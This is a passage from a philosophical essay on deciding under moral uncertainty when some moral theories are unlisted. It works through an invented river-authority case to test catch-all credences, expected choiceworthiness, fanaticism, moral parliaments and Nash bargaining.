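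The number of theories one could construct doesn't determine $h$. An agent can divide a credence of 1% among infinitely many theories as easily as 50%. A theory that matches T1's verdicts in every case will usually favour the same option as T1, but it can still affect the MEC calculation if it assigns larger differences in value.

A rival is more troubling if it agrees with T1 only on the cases people have considered so far. Suppose the authority formed its moral views while deciding about roads and schools. A theory that adds the claims of rivers to T1 fits all those decisions as well as T1 does, so the authority can prefer T1 only because it found T1 more plausible to begin with. But a theory that adds "except on Tuesdays" to T1 also fits every decision the authority has made on other days, and it deserves almost no credence. The argument from constructed rivals therefore works only if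 some of the rivals are plausible before anyone checks them against cases, and the fact that they are easy to construct doesn't show that they are.

### Using a range

These arguments give the authority some reason to hold credence back, but they don't settle how much. Steele and Stefánsson offer a test for any proposed amount. If the authority expects only to become aware of more possibilities by some later date, its credence now should equal the credence it expects to have then. Suppose it plans to spend a year consulting moral philosophers, and thinks it is equally likely to end the year with a credence of 0.1 or 0.3 that neither T1 nor T2 is true. It should hold back 0.2 now. The test lets the authority forecast its own opinions instead of answering an obscure question about unknown theories, though it doesn't provide new evidence.

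An authority that can't make such a forecast might use a range of probabilities. Vallinder thinks we should often recognize that there may be possibilities we haven't conceived of, but he doubts that this straightforwardly requires us to give them a precise probability. De Canson also considers ranges worth exploring. She finds it curious that several critics of catch-alls recommend ranges for other propositions with little evidence, yet reject catch-alls because they can't be given a precise number.

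Suppose that the authority adopts the range from 1% to 20% and, for the moment, that every theory in the catch-all has T3's values. At 1%, the dam scores 7.52 and the weir 6.51. At 20%, the dam scores −1.6 and the weir 4.88. The range includes the 3.6% threshold at which the weir overtakes the dam, so MEC favours the dam at one end and the weir at the other. Leaving the river alone scores 0 throughout the range and is never the best option. A range from 5% to 20%, though almost as wide, would have settled the choice in favour of the weir.

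The authority could adopt a further rule for ranges. If it compared the lowest expected score of each option, it would build the weir, by 4.88 to −1.6. If it allowed any option that is best somewhere in the range, it could build either. MacAskill and colleagues hold that imprecise credences call for the same treatment in moral and factual cases, but this doesn't determine which of these rules is right.

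A range wide enough to be safe may be too wide for evidence to narrow. Vallinder argues that ranges of credence are often subject to "belief inertia", meaning that they stay the same however much evidence comes in. The extreme case is an agent whose range for the catch-all contains every value between 0 and 1. Suppose she learns something that is 100 times as likely if the catch-all is true as if it is false. This raises a credence of 1% to about 50% and a credence of 20% to about 96%. But for any value between 0 and 1, the evidence raises some lower value to it, so her range as a whole stays the same.

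Other philosophers would not assign the catch-all a credence. De Canson reports that Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggest this as one possibility, with the remaining probabilities conditional on one of the explicit theories being true. Shimony similarly calculated probabilities only within a "local" set of hypotheses in a single investigation. This may be enough for a scientist who wants to compare two theories. The authority could likewise say that, if T1 or T2 is true, the dam has an expected choiceworthiness of 8. But it has to decide whether to build the dam without knowing whether either theory is true.

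A precise credence in the catch-all isn't enough for the authority to decide what to build, because the 3.6% threshold depends on T3's values and the catch-all has no values of its own. If the authority holds back 20%, the weir has higher expected choiceworthiness than the dam only if it is more than 5.6 points better according to the catch-all. If it holds back 1%, the difference must exceed 138.6 points. If the authority treats the dam and the weir as equally good according to the catch-all, it builds the dam whether it holds back 1% or 99%.

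## Whether an unlisted theory can be given a choiceworthiness

To include its catch-all in the MEC calculation, the river authority needs to know how choiceworthy the dam, the weir and leaving the river alone would be if T1 and T2 were both false. The catch-all doesn't settle this, because it is true if T3 is true, if any other unlisted theory is true, or if no theory is true. T3 ranks the weir above the dam, but some other unlisted theories rank the dam above the weir, so neither ranking follows from the falsity of T1 and T2. An interval scale requires a ranking, so the catch-all has no unit to compare with a point under T1.

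Ordinary hypotheses can be unspecific too, and people still evaluate options in light of them. Steele and Stefánsson's commuter can prefer driving to cycling on the supposition that some unusual road incident occurs. One way to make sense of her preference is as a rough average over the ways an incident could happen. The authority could average over kinds of theory instead. If $K_1, \dots, K_m$ are the kinds that the catch-all might contain, the value of an option $A$ under the catch-all is

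$$V(A) = w_1\,CW_{K_1}(A) + w_2\,CW_{K_2}(A) + \dots + w_m\,CW_{K_m}(A)$$

Here $w_j$ is the authority's credence that the true theory is of kind $K_j$, on the supposition that it isn't on the list. These inner weights add up to 1. (The formula, like the sums on the river below, is an application of ordinary expected value and not a result from the literature.)

If the authority reserves 10% of its credence for unlisted theories, it might divide that share among three kinds of theory. The first kind has T3's values. The second has the opposite values, 40 for the dam, 2 for the weir and 0 for leaving the river alone. The third values all the options equally. The weir's advantage over the dam under the catch-all is then 38 times the amount by which the first kind's share exceeds the second's. At a credence of 10%, the weir needs an advantage of more than 12.6 points to win, so the first share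 must exceed the second by about 33 percentage points. The authority therefore builds the dam if the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the weir if they are 60%, 20% and 20%.

It is hard to see what could justify one set of weights over the other. If the authority knows nothing about the kinds, it might weight them equally, so the first two cancel out and the dam wins. But it could just as well have divided the first kind into theories about rivers, theories about fish and theories about landscapes. With five equally weighted kinds, theories against the dam get 60% of the weight and theories for it get 20%, so the weir wins. The result of equal weighting therefore depends on how the authority divides the theories.

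### Units for a theory without content

The authority must also express the values of each kind in the same units as T1 and T2. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys several ways of comparing theories, some of which work better than others when one theory is unspecified.

Some of these methods rely on common ground between theories, which nobody can look for in a theory that hasn't been specified. But the authority can include the common ground when it describes a kind of unlisted theory. For example, it might consider theories that value benefits to people exactly as T1 does and also value something else. Those theories share a unit with T1 by definition. This doesn't help with unlisted theories that reject T1's view of benefits to people.

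William MacAskill once argued that choiceworthiness is like electric charge, a quantity that isn't arbitrary even though its unit is. If so, an option has a definite choiceworthiness according to a theory even if no one has heard of that theory. The authority would not know this number, but credences are meant to deal with that kind of ignorance.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* favours an approach, proposed by Jennifer Carr in 2020, that dispenses with theories. The agent spreads her credence directly over the amounts of choiceworthiness an option might have, and takes the average. The authority would ask how likely it is that the dam is 40 points worse than the weir, where 10 points might be the gap on T1 between the dam and leaving the river alone. It could answer without knowing which theory would make this true. This seems to me the most natural way to give a catch-all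 a value, since it doesn't require the content that the catch-all lacks. But the authority still has to decide how much credence each amount deserves, which is as hard as choosing the inner weights.

Lockhart's normalization, by contrast, makes the weights almost irrelevant. It limits the weir's advantage under the catch-all to 10 points, so at a credence of 10% the dam's expected choiceworthiness is higher by at least 0.02 points, whatever the catch-all contains. The authority reaches this conclusion without learning anything about the theories it hasn't considered, which is a stronger reason to doubt the method than to choose the dam.

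### Two values that drop out

An authority with no idea what the catch-all contains may want to give it a neutral value, but neither of the two obvious candidates can change which option the authority chooses. One gives every option the same value, on the ground that the authority has no reason to favour any of them. The other gives each option its average value on the listed theories, on the ground that unlisted theories are probably much like listed ones.

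Write $h$ for the credence in the catch-all, which is less than 1, and $EC(A)$ for the expected choiceworthiness of $A$ on the original list. The new total for $A$ is $(1-h)\,EC(A) + h\,V(A)$, so the lead of $A$ over a rival $B$ is

$$(1-h)\,[EC(A) - EC(B)] + h\,[V(A) - V(B)]$$

If every option has the same value under the catch-all, then $V(A) - V(B) = 0$, and A's lead over B is its old lead multiplied by $1-h$. Since $1-h$ is positive, whichever option was ahead is still ahead. In the river case with $h = 0.1$ and a common value of $v$, the dam scores $7.2 + 0.1v$, the weir $5.94 + 0.1v$ and leaving the river alone $0.1v$. The dam scores highest for every $v$, including −1,000,000.

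If the catch-all takes the listed average, then $V(A) = EC(A)$, and the new total is $(1-h)\,EC(A) + h\,EC(A) = EC(A)$. The dam still scores 8, the weir 6.6 and leaving the river alone 0, as before the authority held back $h$.

Both results are instances of a more general one. Suppose $V(A) = a\,EC(A) + c$, with the same $a$ and $c$ for every option $A$. The lead of $A$ over $B$ is then multiplied by $1 - h + ha$, and the ranking stays the same as long as that factor is positive. At $h = 0.1$ this holds for any $a$ above −9. Even if the authority thinks that the unlisted theories tend to reverse the verdicts of the listed ones, with differences in choiceworthiness eight times as large, it should still build the dam.

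A catch-all value that leaves the ranking unchanged still rests on assumptions. If an authority gives the dam and the weir the same value under the catch-all, it assumes that unlisted theories don't on average oppose the dam. If it uses the average of the listed theories instead, it treats T1 and T2 as a fair sample of moral theories, though both count only people.

### A penalty for what cannot be undone

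One might object that the catch-all should count against the dam because a dam is permanent. The authority can remove a weir or build a dam later, but it can't restore a flooded valley. If the authority gives the dam −40 under the catch-all and the other two options 0, the dam scores 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, the weir scores 5.94 and leaving the river alone scores 0, so the authority builds the weir.

The penalty alone determined the result here. The dam would still have ranked first with a penalty of 12 points but not with 13, and the permanence of dams gives no reason to prefer either figure. It is also unclear why permanence should count against an option under unlisted theories in general. If the authority doesn't build, people go without cheap electricity for years they can't get back. A theory that treats this deprivation as a grave wrong would penalize not building the dam.

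A better argument for caution about the dam is that the authority might discover a new theory and then be unable to act on it. But this argument concerns the value of waiting, which depends on how likely the authority is to learn something and what it would do differently. It doesn't show that the dam is worse according to the theories in the catch-all.

### Intervals

The authority might use intervals because it can't defend any single number. Suppose the dam's value under the catch-all is between −40 and 20, and the weir's is between −10 and 10. The dam's total then ranges from 7.2 − 4 = 3.2 to 7.2 + 2 = 9.2, and the weir's from 5.94 − 1 = 4.94 to 5.94 + 1 = 6.94.

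| Value under the catch-all | Dam | Small weir | Leave the river alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same value $v$ for every option | 7.2 + 0.1$v$ | 5.94 + 0.1$v$ | 0.1$v$ | Dam |
| The listed theories' average | 8 | 6.6 | 0 | Dam |
| −40 for the dam, 0 for the others | 3.2 | 5.94 | 0 | Small weir |
| −40 to 20 for the dam, −10 to 10 for the weir, 0 for leaving the river alone | 3.2 to 9.2 | 4.94 to 6.94 | 0 | Dam and weir unranked |

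In the last row, the dam may be better than the weir by up to 4.26 points or worse by up to 3.74, so the two are unranked. Leaving the river alone is worse than both.

Two options can still be ranked when their intervals overlap. If the dam and the weir could each have any value from −40 to 20 under the catch-all, but always had the same value as each other, their totals would overlap from 3.2 to 7.94, yet the dam's total would always be 1.26 points higher. The authority should therefore ask how far apart the two values could be. If it is sure that the weir's advantage under the catch-all is below 12.6 points, it can choose the dam, even if it knows nothing else about the catch-all.

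*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* develops a related idea, imprecise choiceworthiness, for theories that don't fix precise values. Someone asked for the latitude of Chile, for example, should give a range, because there is no single correct figure to be uncertain about. The authority's intervals for its catch-all instead describe what it can't rule out. T3 does give the dam a precise value, but the authority doesn't know which theory is true. Evidence could therefore narrow its intervals, but not the range of Chile's latitudes.

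If the authority has to choose before it has such evidence, it needs a further rule, as it did with a range of credences. It would choose the weir if it compared the lowest totals (4.94 to 3.2), but the dam if it compared the midpoints (6.2 to 5.94).

### A utility for the unknown

Economists have worked out how a person could have a utility for something she can't describe. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) give the example of someone choosing between two medications. Each may succeed, fail, or have a consequence that nobody has thought of, which they label $x$ and define as "none of the above". A state of the world specifies what each medication would do. Each has three possible outcomes, so there are nine states, and in four of them neither medication leads to $x$.

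They infer the person's utilities from her choices among the medications and among bets on the states. A bet can offer "whatever new consequence turns up" as a prize only in the five states where one does turn up, because the other four have no new consequence to give her. So nobody can offer her $x$ for certain, which rules out the most direct way of finding out what $x$ is worth to her.

Karni and Vierø avoid the problem by assuming seven axioms. Three are standard in expected utility theory: her preferences must form a consistent ranking, no option may be infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing two options with a third in the same proportion mustn't reverse her preference between them. The fourth requires her to be indifferent between two randomized choices that give her the same chances of the same consequences in every state. Monotonicity requires, roughly, that an improvement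 in one state improves the whole option, and nontriviality requires that she prefers something to something else. Separability requires that, in the states where something new happens, her ranking of consequences, including $x$, doesn't depend on what she would get in the other states.

A person satisfies these axioms exactly when she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, with a probability for every state, a utility for each known consequence, and a utility for $x$. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medication succeeds 70% of the time and has no unknown effects. The new one succeeds 75% of the time, fails 15% of the time, and does something unforeseen 10% of the time. If $u$ is her utility for $x$, the new medication is worth $0.75 + 0.1u$ to her. If she takes the old one, $u$ must be below −0.5. Karni and Vierø note that such a person might happily bet that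 the new medication is more likely to succeed. Betting on the new medication while taking the old one is a sign that she is considering unforeseen effects.

They interpret $u$ as her attitude to the unknown. A person with a higher $u$ is more excited by the unknown, or less afraid of it, than a person with a lower $u$. *A Representation Result for Choice under Conscious Unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) similarly characterizes an "ignorance aversion" towards uncertainty that comes from factors a person is unaware of.

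This model is hard to apply to the river because its options differ in how likely they are to lead to the unknown, and the river options don't. The new medication has a 10% chance of an unforeseen effect and the old one has none, so a single utility for $x$ is enough to separate them. But whether T1 and T2 are both false doesn't depend on what the authority builds. The catch-all has a credence of 10% for the dam, the weir and leaving the river alone, so if the unknown has one utility, it contributes the same amount to each option and drops out of the comparison.

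*Lost in objective translation* (Vierø 2022) removes the restriction to a single utility. Because people expect different surprises from different actions, its model lets the utility of the unknown vary with both the action and the state. The authority could then give the dam a lower value than the weir under the catch-all. In the paper's main example, two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions and differ only in their names. Someone prefers the first to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second, because she associates the first with a pleasant surprise and the second with a nasty one. Vierø shows that such a person can be consistent, which is all the model is meant to show. But we wouldn't say that this person has any reason to prefer the first vaccine, and an authority that dreads the dam in the same way may have no more reason to reject it.

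I think this is the main obstacle to using an attitude in place of moral reasons. Two authorities, one timid and the other adventurous, could have the same evidence and credences, and neither would be making a mistake by the standards of these models. Yet the choiceworthiness of the dam can't depend on which of them is in office. Another problem is that the economists infer a person's utility for the unknown from her choices, whereas the authority hasn't chosen yet and wants to know what to do.

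Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, would deliberately put attitudes into the calculation. He thinks MEC is wrong to ask how much value a theory assigns to an option, and that the agent should instead ask how much she would desire the option, supposing that the theory is true. Her desires are a compromise between morality and her other concerns. Because they all belong to one person, she doesn't need to compare one theory's units with another's. His idea extends easily to the catch-all, at least in principle. The authority asks how much it wants the dam, supposing that T1 and T2 are both false.

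Makins is concerned with instrumental rationality, meaning how well a person's choices serve her ends, and he accepts that someone may be rational in this sense and still deserve moral criticism. So an answer to his question can be rational for the authority without being a good guide to what is right. If the authority wants only to do what is right, then how much it wants the dam, supposing T1 and T2 are false, depends on what it thinks the true theory would then be, so it must again choose inner weights.

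### Reasons for liking or disliking a surprise

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a value for the unknown can express more than how much someone enjoys surprises. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead under each contingency she can describe, yet decide against it because of what might happen that she can't describe. In their model, the catch-all has its own column in her decision table, with a separate entry for each option. If the entry for going ahead is bad enough, she maximizes expected utility by refusing.

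She can give grounds for the entry, so it is more than a mood. She may know that past technological upheavals had unforeseen effects, mostly harmful disruptions of natural and social systems. Steele and Stefánsson think that this is much like ordinary reasoning from incomplete descriptions. People decide to go to a film festival partly because they hope to discover genres they have never heard of, and they have no trouble comparing the festival with an evening at home.

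They also propose a principle for preferences that parallels their test for credences. If you predict that you will prefer $B$ to $A$ once you are aware of more possibilities, and nothing else about you will change, you shouldn't prefer $A$ now. Suppose the authority thinks that, after a year of consulting philosophers, it is equally likely to judge the weir 6 points better overall or the dam 2 points better. On average it expects to favour the weir by 2 points, so it should favour the weir now.

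Steele and Stefánsson don't apply the principle to experiences that change a person's fundamental values. This restriction is serious in the moral case. If the authority learns of T3 and comes to care about rivers for their own sake, one could say that its values have changed and that its present self has no reason to defer. One could also say that it always wanted to do the right thing and has learned more about what that is. I find the second description more natural for an agent who follows MEC, because she already treats moral theories as things she might be wrong about. But someone who thinks that moral inquiry creates values instead of discovering them can't use that description.

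### Fanaticism

If the catch-all's values differ between options, it can determine the recommendation by itself. Makins describes "swamping", which philosophers also call fanaticism, in which an implausible theory determines the choice because it assigns enormous differences in value. Makins distinguishes this from the problem of infinite values because swamping produces a definite recommendation, though one that few people would accept.

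The two problems combine in a catch-all. Suppose it contains an endless series of kinds, with inner weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that the weir's advantage under them is 3 points, 9 points, 27 points and so on. The first three contribute 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 points, and the contributions keep growing. Every theory in the series has finite stakes, but the sum has no limit, so any nonzero credence in the catch-all would rule out the dam. If every second kind favoured the dam instead, the running total would swing back and forth more and more widely, and MEC would recommend nothing.

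One reply is to cap the difference in choiceworthiness that a theory can assign between two options. With a cap of 12 points, a catch-all with a credence of 10% can't overturn the dam's lead. Makins allows that bounded values might work against swamping but says that they bring contested issues of their own. One such issue is where to set the cap. In the river case, a cap of 50 would let the catch-all overturn the dam's lead, and nothing about morality seems to favour either cap.

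Another reply is that credence should fall as the stakes rise. It seems reasonable to be more sceptical of a theory on which a dam matters a million times more than it does on T1. If the inner weights in the series were 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the weir's advantage under the catch-all would add up to 9 points, and the dam would have the higher expected choiceworthiness. But this reply works only if the weights fall faster than the stakes grow, and general scepticism about extreme theories doesn't guarantee that.

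Extreme theories against the dam and equally extreme ones in its favour cancel out only if the authority has no evidence about which way extreme theories lean. Suppose it puts an inner weight of one in a thousand on theories with a million points at stake, and assigns 51% of that weight to theories against the dam and 49% to theories in favour. The weir then gains 0.001 × 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20 points, which is enough to change the choice. Almost any evidence about unlisted theories would create an imbalance this large.

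The axioms of the economists' models limit the problem to different degrees. Karni and Vierø rule out an infinite utility for the unknown but allow a finite one of any size. They contrast their model with one by Grant and Quiggin, in which every act that is open to an unfavourable surprise ranks below every act that isn't, whatever the chances. This rule is fanatical. If an authority followed it and thought that only the dam was open to an unfavourable moral surprise, it would reject the dam however small its credence in the catch-all.

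None of these replies removes the problem, but they show where it comes from. The authority can prevent fanaticism by limiting the stakes or the weights, but to set either limit it needs a view about theories it hasn't considered.

### Infectious incomparability

Some theories don't supply any numbers to add up. Makins gives the Ten Commandments as an example. They forbid coveting and require people to keep the Sabbath, but they don't measure how much worse one violation is than another, or even rank options by how well they comply. If the authority has any credence in such a theory, even one in a million, one term of the sum is missing and the total is undefined for every option. Philosophers call this infectious incomparability, because a theory that can't rank the options prevents the agent from ranking them either.

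An agent with a short list of well-behaved theories doesn't have this problem, but an agent with a catch-all for unlisted theories almost certainly does, since she can hardly be sure that all of them are well-behaved. If a theory treats the options as equal, its values cancel when the options are compared, but if it doesn't compare the options, the values it fails to supply are still missing. Even the possibility that no moral theory is true is harmless only if it means that the options are tied.

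*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether merely ordinal theories deserve any credence. On a theory that only ranks options, giving $4,999 to the Against Malaria Foundation could be worse than giving $5,000, and bombing a school worse than both, but the bombing couldn't be *much* worse, which is absurd. Theories that look merely ordinal probably include some information about how much better or worse options are, even if it falls short of precise numbers. This is a good reason to doubt any particular ordinal theory. It is a weaker reason to give zero credence to every ordinal theory that anyone might ever propose, and any credence above zero still leaves expected choiceworthiness undefined.

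The authority could also leave the unranked part out of the calculation. If 4 of the 10 percentage points in its catch-all belong to theories that don't compare any of the options, it could drop them and work with the other 96. Those theories don't favour any option, so the result doesn't seem to conflict with them. But a theory may rank both the dam and the weir far below leaving the river alone, without comparing them with each other. If the authority drops that theory entirely, it loses a comparison that might have affected the result.

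A less drastic approach is to use intervals. Suppose the authority has 99% of its credence in T1 and T2, in the usual proportions, and 1% in an unlisted theory that implies only that the dam and the weir are within 50 points of each other. The listed theories put the dam ahead by 1.386 points, and the unlisted theory can change this by at most half a point, so the dam still wins. This result depends on the 50-point limit. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* acknowledges that a merely ordinal theory has no such limit, and that the decision rules that can still handle one would be "extraordinarily permissive", excluding little more than options that some alternative matches or beats on every admissible assignment of values.

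For theories that lack the structure MEC needs, MacAskill and colleagues would switch to other methods, including some borrowed from voting that need only rankings. If the authority used a voting method for all its theories, however, it would discard what T1 and T2 imply about how much options differ in choiceworthiness, which was the reason for preferring MEC to simpler rules. Voting also can't include a catch-all, because a catch-all doesn't rank the options.

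### Evidence for unequal values

Since equal values cancel out, the authority needs evidence that unlisted theories assign different values to the dam and the weir on average. At a credence of 10%, the difference must be more than 12.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the dam and doing nothing on T1. Evidence that unlisted theories tend to oppose dams isn't enough unless it also gives some indication of how strongly they oppose them.

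The most useful evidence probably comes from comparing what the options affect with what the listed theories leave out. The dam would affect the river, the fish and the trees in the valley more than the weir would, so its choiceworthiness could vary more under unlisted theories that give weight to these things. This supports wider intervals for the dam than for the weir. It also supports a lower average for the dam if, as seems likely, theories that value rivers or fish usually object to large changes in them.

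The authority could also look at moral considerations that people overlooked in the past and check which options they favoured. This would be the moral equivalent of Steele and Stefánsson's record of technological surprises. If the interests of slaves, women and animals are typical, overlooked considerations tend to concern those who are harmed by a project and have no say in it. But these examples aren't a random sample, because people remember the cases that led to reform. Someone would also have to count the cases in which a new moral idea gave people a reason to build something.

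At least one past surprise about the facts favoured a dam. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. As Steele and Stefánsson point out, the decision-makers didn't consider the effect on the climate, and so were unaware of one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower. Penalising large and permanent projects to allow for everything they didn't know would have pushed them towards coal.

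## Moral parliaments when a theory has no delegates

MEC needs a value for every option under every theory, in shared units, and the river authority can't easily supply those values for its catch-all. A moral parliament, in which delegates for the theories bargain and vote, needs no shared units, so it might seem better suited to theories that nobody has specified. Nick Bostrom gave an early description of the idea in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord. He offered it as a metaphor that "seems to get things roughly right" and admitted that it was somewhat under-determined.

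### Seats, deals and votes

The simplest parliament has 100 seats, one for each percentage point of credence. With only T1 and T2 on the authority's list, T1 has 60 delegates and T2 has 40. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, T1's delegates would never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, a rule that Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. Under this rule even a large majority has a reason to bargain, because every vote for an option it dislikes makes that option a little more likely to win. The agent then takes the option with the most votes instead of holding a lottery, and the delegates never learn this.

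T1's and T2's delegates can't make a deal that benefits both, because moving a vote from the dam to the weir is always worse by T1's values and better by T2's. The dam wins by 60 votes to 40.

Now suppose the authority lists T3, on which the river has claims of its own, with a credence of 10%. T1 then has 54 seats, T2 has 36 and T3 has 10. If all the delegates vote for their favourite option, they expect a 54% chance of the dam, a 36% chance of the weir and a 10% chance of leaving the river alone. By T1's values this is worth 0.54 × 10 + 0.36 × 7 = 7.92, and by T3's values 0.54 × (−40) + 0.36 × (−2) = −22.32. But leaving the river alone is T1's worst option, so T3's delegates have something to sell. They can offer to vote for the weir if 23 of T1's delegates do the same. (The votes and deals are invented, like the rest of the river case.)

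| | Votes: dam / weir / leave alone | Worth by T1's values | By T2's | By T3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 54 / 36 / 10 | 7.92 | 4.86 | −22.32 |
| 5 of T1's delegates switch | 49 / 51 / 0 | 8.47 | 5.51 | −20.62 |
| 23 of T1's delegates switch | 31 / 69 / 0 | 7.93 | 5.69 | −13.78 |

T1's delegates gain only 0.01 if 23 of them switch, and they would refuse to switch a 24th. But the weir also wins if only 5 switch, and the dam still wins if fewer than 4 do. Bostrom's rules and Newberry and Ord's don't determine how many would switch, so T3's ten seats can change the result but don't guarantee a change. If the authority has never considered T3, nobody in its parliament has anything to offer T1's delegates in return for votes for the weir.

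T3's share of the seats limits its influence on this decision. If all of T3's values were a hundred times as large, its delegates would still have only ten votes to offer, and T1's delegates would still refuse to switch a 24th vote. Newberry and Ord count this as protection against fanaticism. Even with the best deal its delegates could get, T3 needs about 3.4% of the seats for the weir to receive the most votes. Below that, leaving T3 off the list makes no difference to a parliament that decides only about the river, however high the stakes are according to T3. Under MEC, higher stakes would lower the credence T3 needs to change the decision.

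The deal depends on T1's delegates being wrong about the voting rule. The dam would have won without the deal, so by T1's values the deal replaces an outcome worth 10 with one worth 7. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this and say that, since the parliament is imaginary, we can stipulate that its delegates don't know the actual rule. This seems a fair way to give minorities some weight, but it means the authority can't defend the weir as a bargain that well-informed supporters of T1 would accept.

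A single small party can also decide the outcome in Newberry and Ord's own example. Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that counts vertebrates but not clams, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. Only the ten delegates for the view that counts all animals strongly object to the clams. If Kira had never thought of that view, the linguine would be the natural compromise, permissible under theories with about 56% of her remaining credence.

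A small party can do even better when the parliament decides several issues together. Bostrom describes someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total happiness. She might live selfishly but give part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates give up influence on other issues to get their way on this donation. T3's delegates could likewise trade their votes on roads and schools for votes on dams.

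Deciding issues separately also has theoretical drawbacks. Newberry and Ord show that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate votes, and that a series of separate decisions can be worse than an available alternative according to every theory. A single session covering every decision in the agent's life would avoid this, but they consider it impractical. A single session is also a problem when the list of theories is incomplete, because delegates for a theory discovered a year later would arrive after everything had been decided.

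### Ten reserved seats

The authority might give the ten seats to its catch-all instead of T3. T3's delegates could make a deal with T1's because they wanted the weir to beat the dam. The catch-all doesn't rank the options, so its delegates would have nothing to gain from a deal.

The ten reserved seats still have votes, and the authority has to decide what happens to them. If they abstain, the dam wins by 54 to 36. Abstention preserves the three-to-two ratio between T1 and T2, so the dam wins however many seats the authority reserves, unless it reserves them all. Abstaining is the parliamentary version of giving every option the same value under the catch-all, in which case the catch-all doesn't affect how MEC ranks the options.

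Random votes don't help either. If each of the ten delegates picks one of the three options at random, the dam stays 18 votes ahead on average. Even if all ten happened to pick the weir, the dam would win by 54 to 46.

The authority could instead give the ten delegates a standing instruction to back the less drastic of the two leading options. Suppose this means the weir. If $h$ is the reserved share of the seats, the weir gets $0.4(1-h) + h$ of the votes and the dam gets $0.6(1-h)$, so the weir wins only if

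$$h > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The instruction changes the outcome only if at least 17 seats are reserved. That threshold depends on how evenly the listed theories divide. If T1 and T2 had split the original credence 51 to 49, reserving about 2% of the seats would have been enough, and if they had split it 70 to 30, it would have taken about 29%. This is an odd way to allow for unknown theories, because the balance between T1 and T2 has no obvious connection with how much is at stake according to the theories the authority has missed.

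A more aggressive instruction would be more effective. The authority could tell the ten delegates to vote for leaving the river alone unless enough of T1's delegates agree to support the weir. T1's delegates would then face the same lottery as they did with T3, and would have the same reason to make a deal. Ten seats could then be enough for the weir to win, even though they are not enough when they back the weir from the start. However, the catch-all's delegates would be bluffing on the authority's instructions, whereas T3's delegates honestly prefer what they first demand. *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of ways to decide under moral uncertainty by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, leaves open whether to let bargainers extort one another and how to prevent it.

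Someone also has to write the instructions for the delegates in the reserved seats. If the existing delegates voted on them, T1's majority would instruct those delegates to support the dam. If the authority wrote them, it would have to decide what counts as drastic. If it used physical change to the river, the dam would be the most drastic option and leaving the river alone the least, which is T3's ranking. Leaving the river alone might be the most drastic option if the measure were how many people go without cheap electricity. Choosing either measure means taking a moral view about which changes matter. If the authority finds that view plausible, it should add it to the list with its own credence. If it doesn't, there seems to be no good reason for ten delegates to vote for it.

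The best defence of such an instruction is that it summarizes evidence about missing theories, such as the record of moral considerations that people once overlooked. It would then be a forecast of how the missing theories would rank the options, as reliable as the evidence behind it. But delegates need more than a ranking to bargain. To decide whether to give up ten votes for leaving the river alone in return for five of T1's votes, a delegate has to know how much worse the dam is than the weir, compared with how much worse the weir is than doing nothing. With a parliament, the authority doesn't have to compare the catch-all's units with T1's, but it still has to say how large the differences between the options are on the catch-all's own scale before the catch-all's delegates can trade.

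### What happens if the bargainers disagree

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament's informal negotiations with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. The bargainers are the moral theories in which the agent has non-zero credence, so a missing theory can't be one of them. The agent chooses the option $x$, which may be a lottery, that maximizes

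$$[u_1(x) - u_1(d)]^{p_1} \times \dots \times [u_n(x) - u_n(d)]^{p_n}$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is the choiceworthiness of $x$ according to theory $T_i$, and $p_i$ is the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point $d$ is what would happen if the bargainers failed to agree. An option is a candidate only if it is at least as good as $d$ according to every theory. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a positive number doesn't change which option wins, so the formula requires no intertheoretic comparisons.

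When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious fact of this kind about moral theories, so they consider several disagreement points. One is doing nothing, which in the river case means leaving the river alone. Another gives each theory the lowest value available to it. Under the "random dictator" proposal, the agent holds a lottery in which each theory's chance of having its favourite option chosen equals her credence in it. Applied to the river, the formula gives these results:

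| Disagreement point | T3 missing | T3 listed at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Dam | Leave the river alone |
| Each theory's lowest value | Dam | Lottery: about 30% dam, 70% weir |
| Random dictator | Lottery: 60% dam, 40% weir | Lottery: about 49% dam, 51% weir |

The omission matters most if the disagreement point is leaving the river alone, because T3 would then have a veto if it were listed. According to T3, the dam and the weir are both worse than leaving the river alone, so neither would be a candidate, even if the authority's credence in T3 were one in a million.

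With a random dictator, omitting T3 also changes the disagreement point. Without T3, failure to agree leads to a lottery between the dam and the weir, and no other lottery is better according to both T1 and T2. When T3 is listed, failure might lead to leaving the river alone, which T1's and T2's bargainers both want to avoid. They can then agree with T3's bargainer on a lottery between the dam and the weir that all three prefer to the disagreement point.

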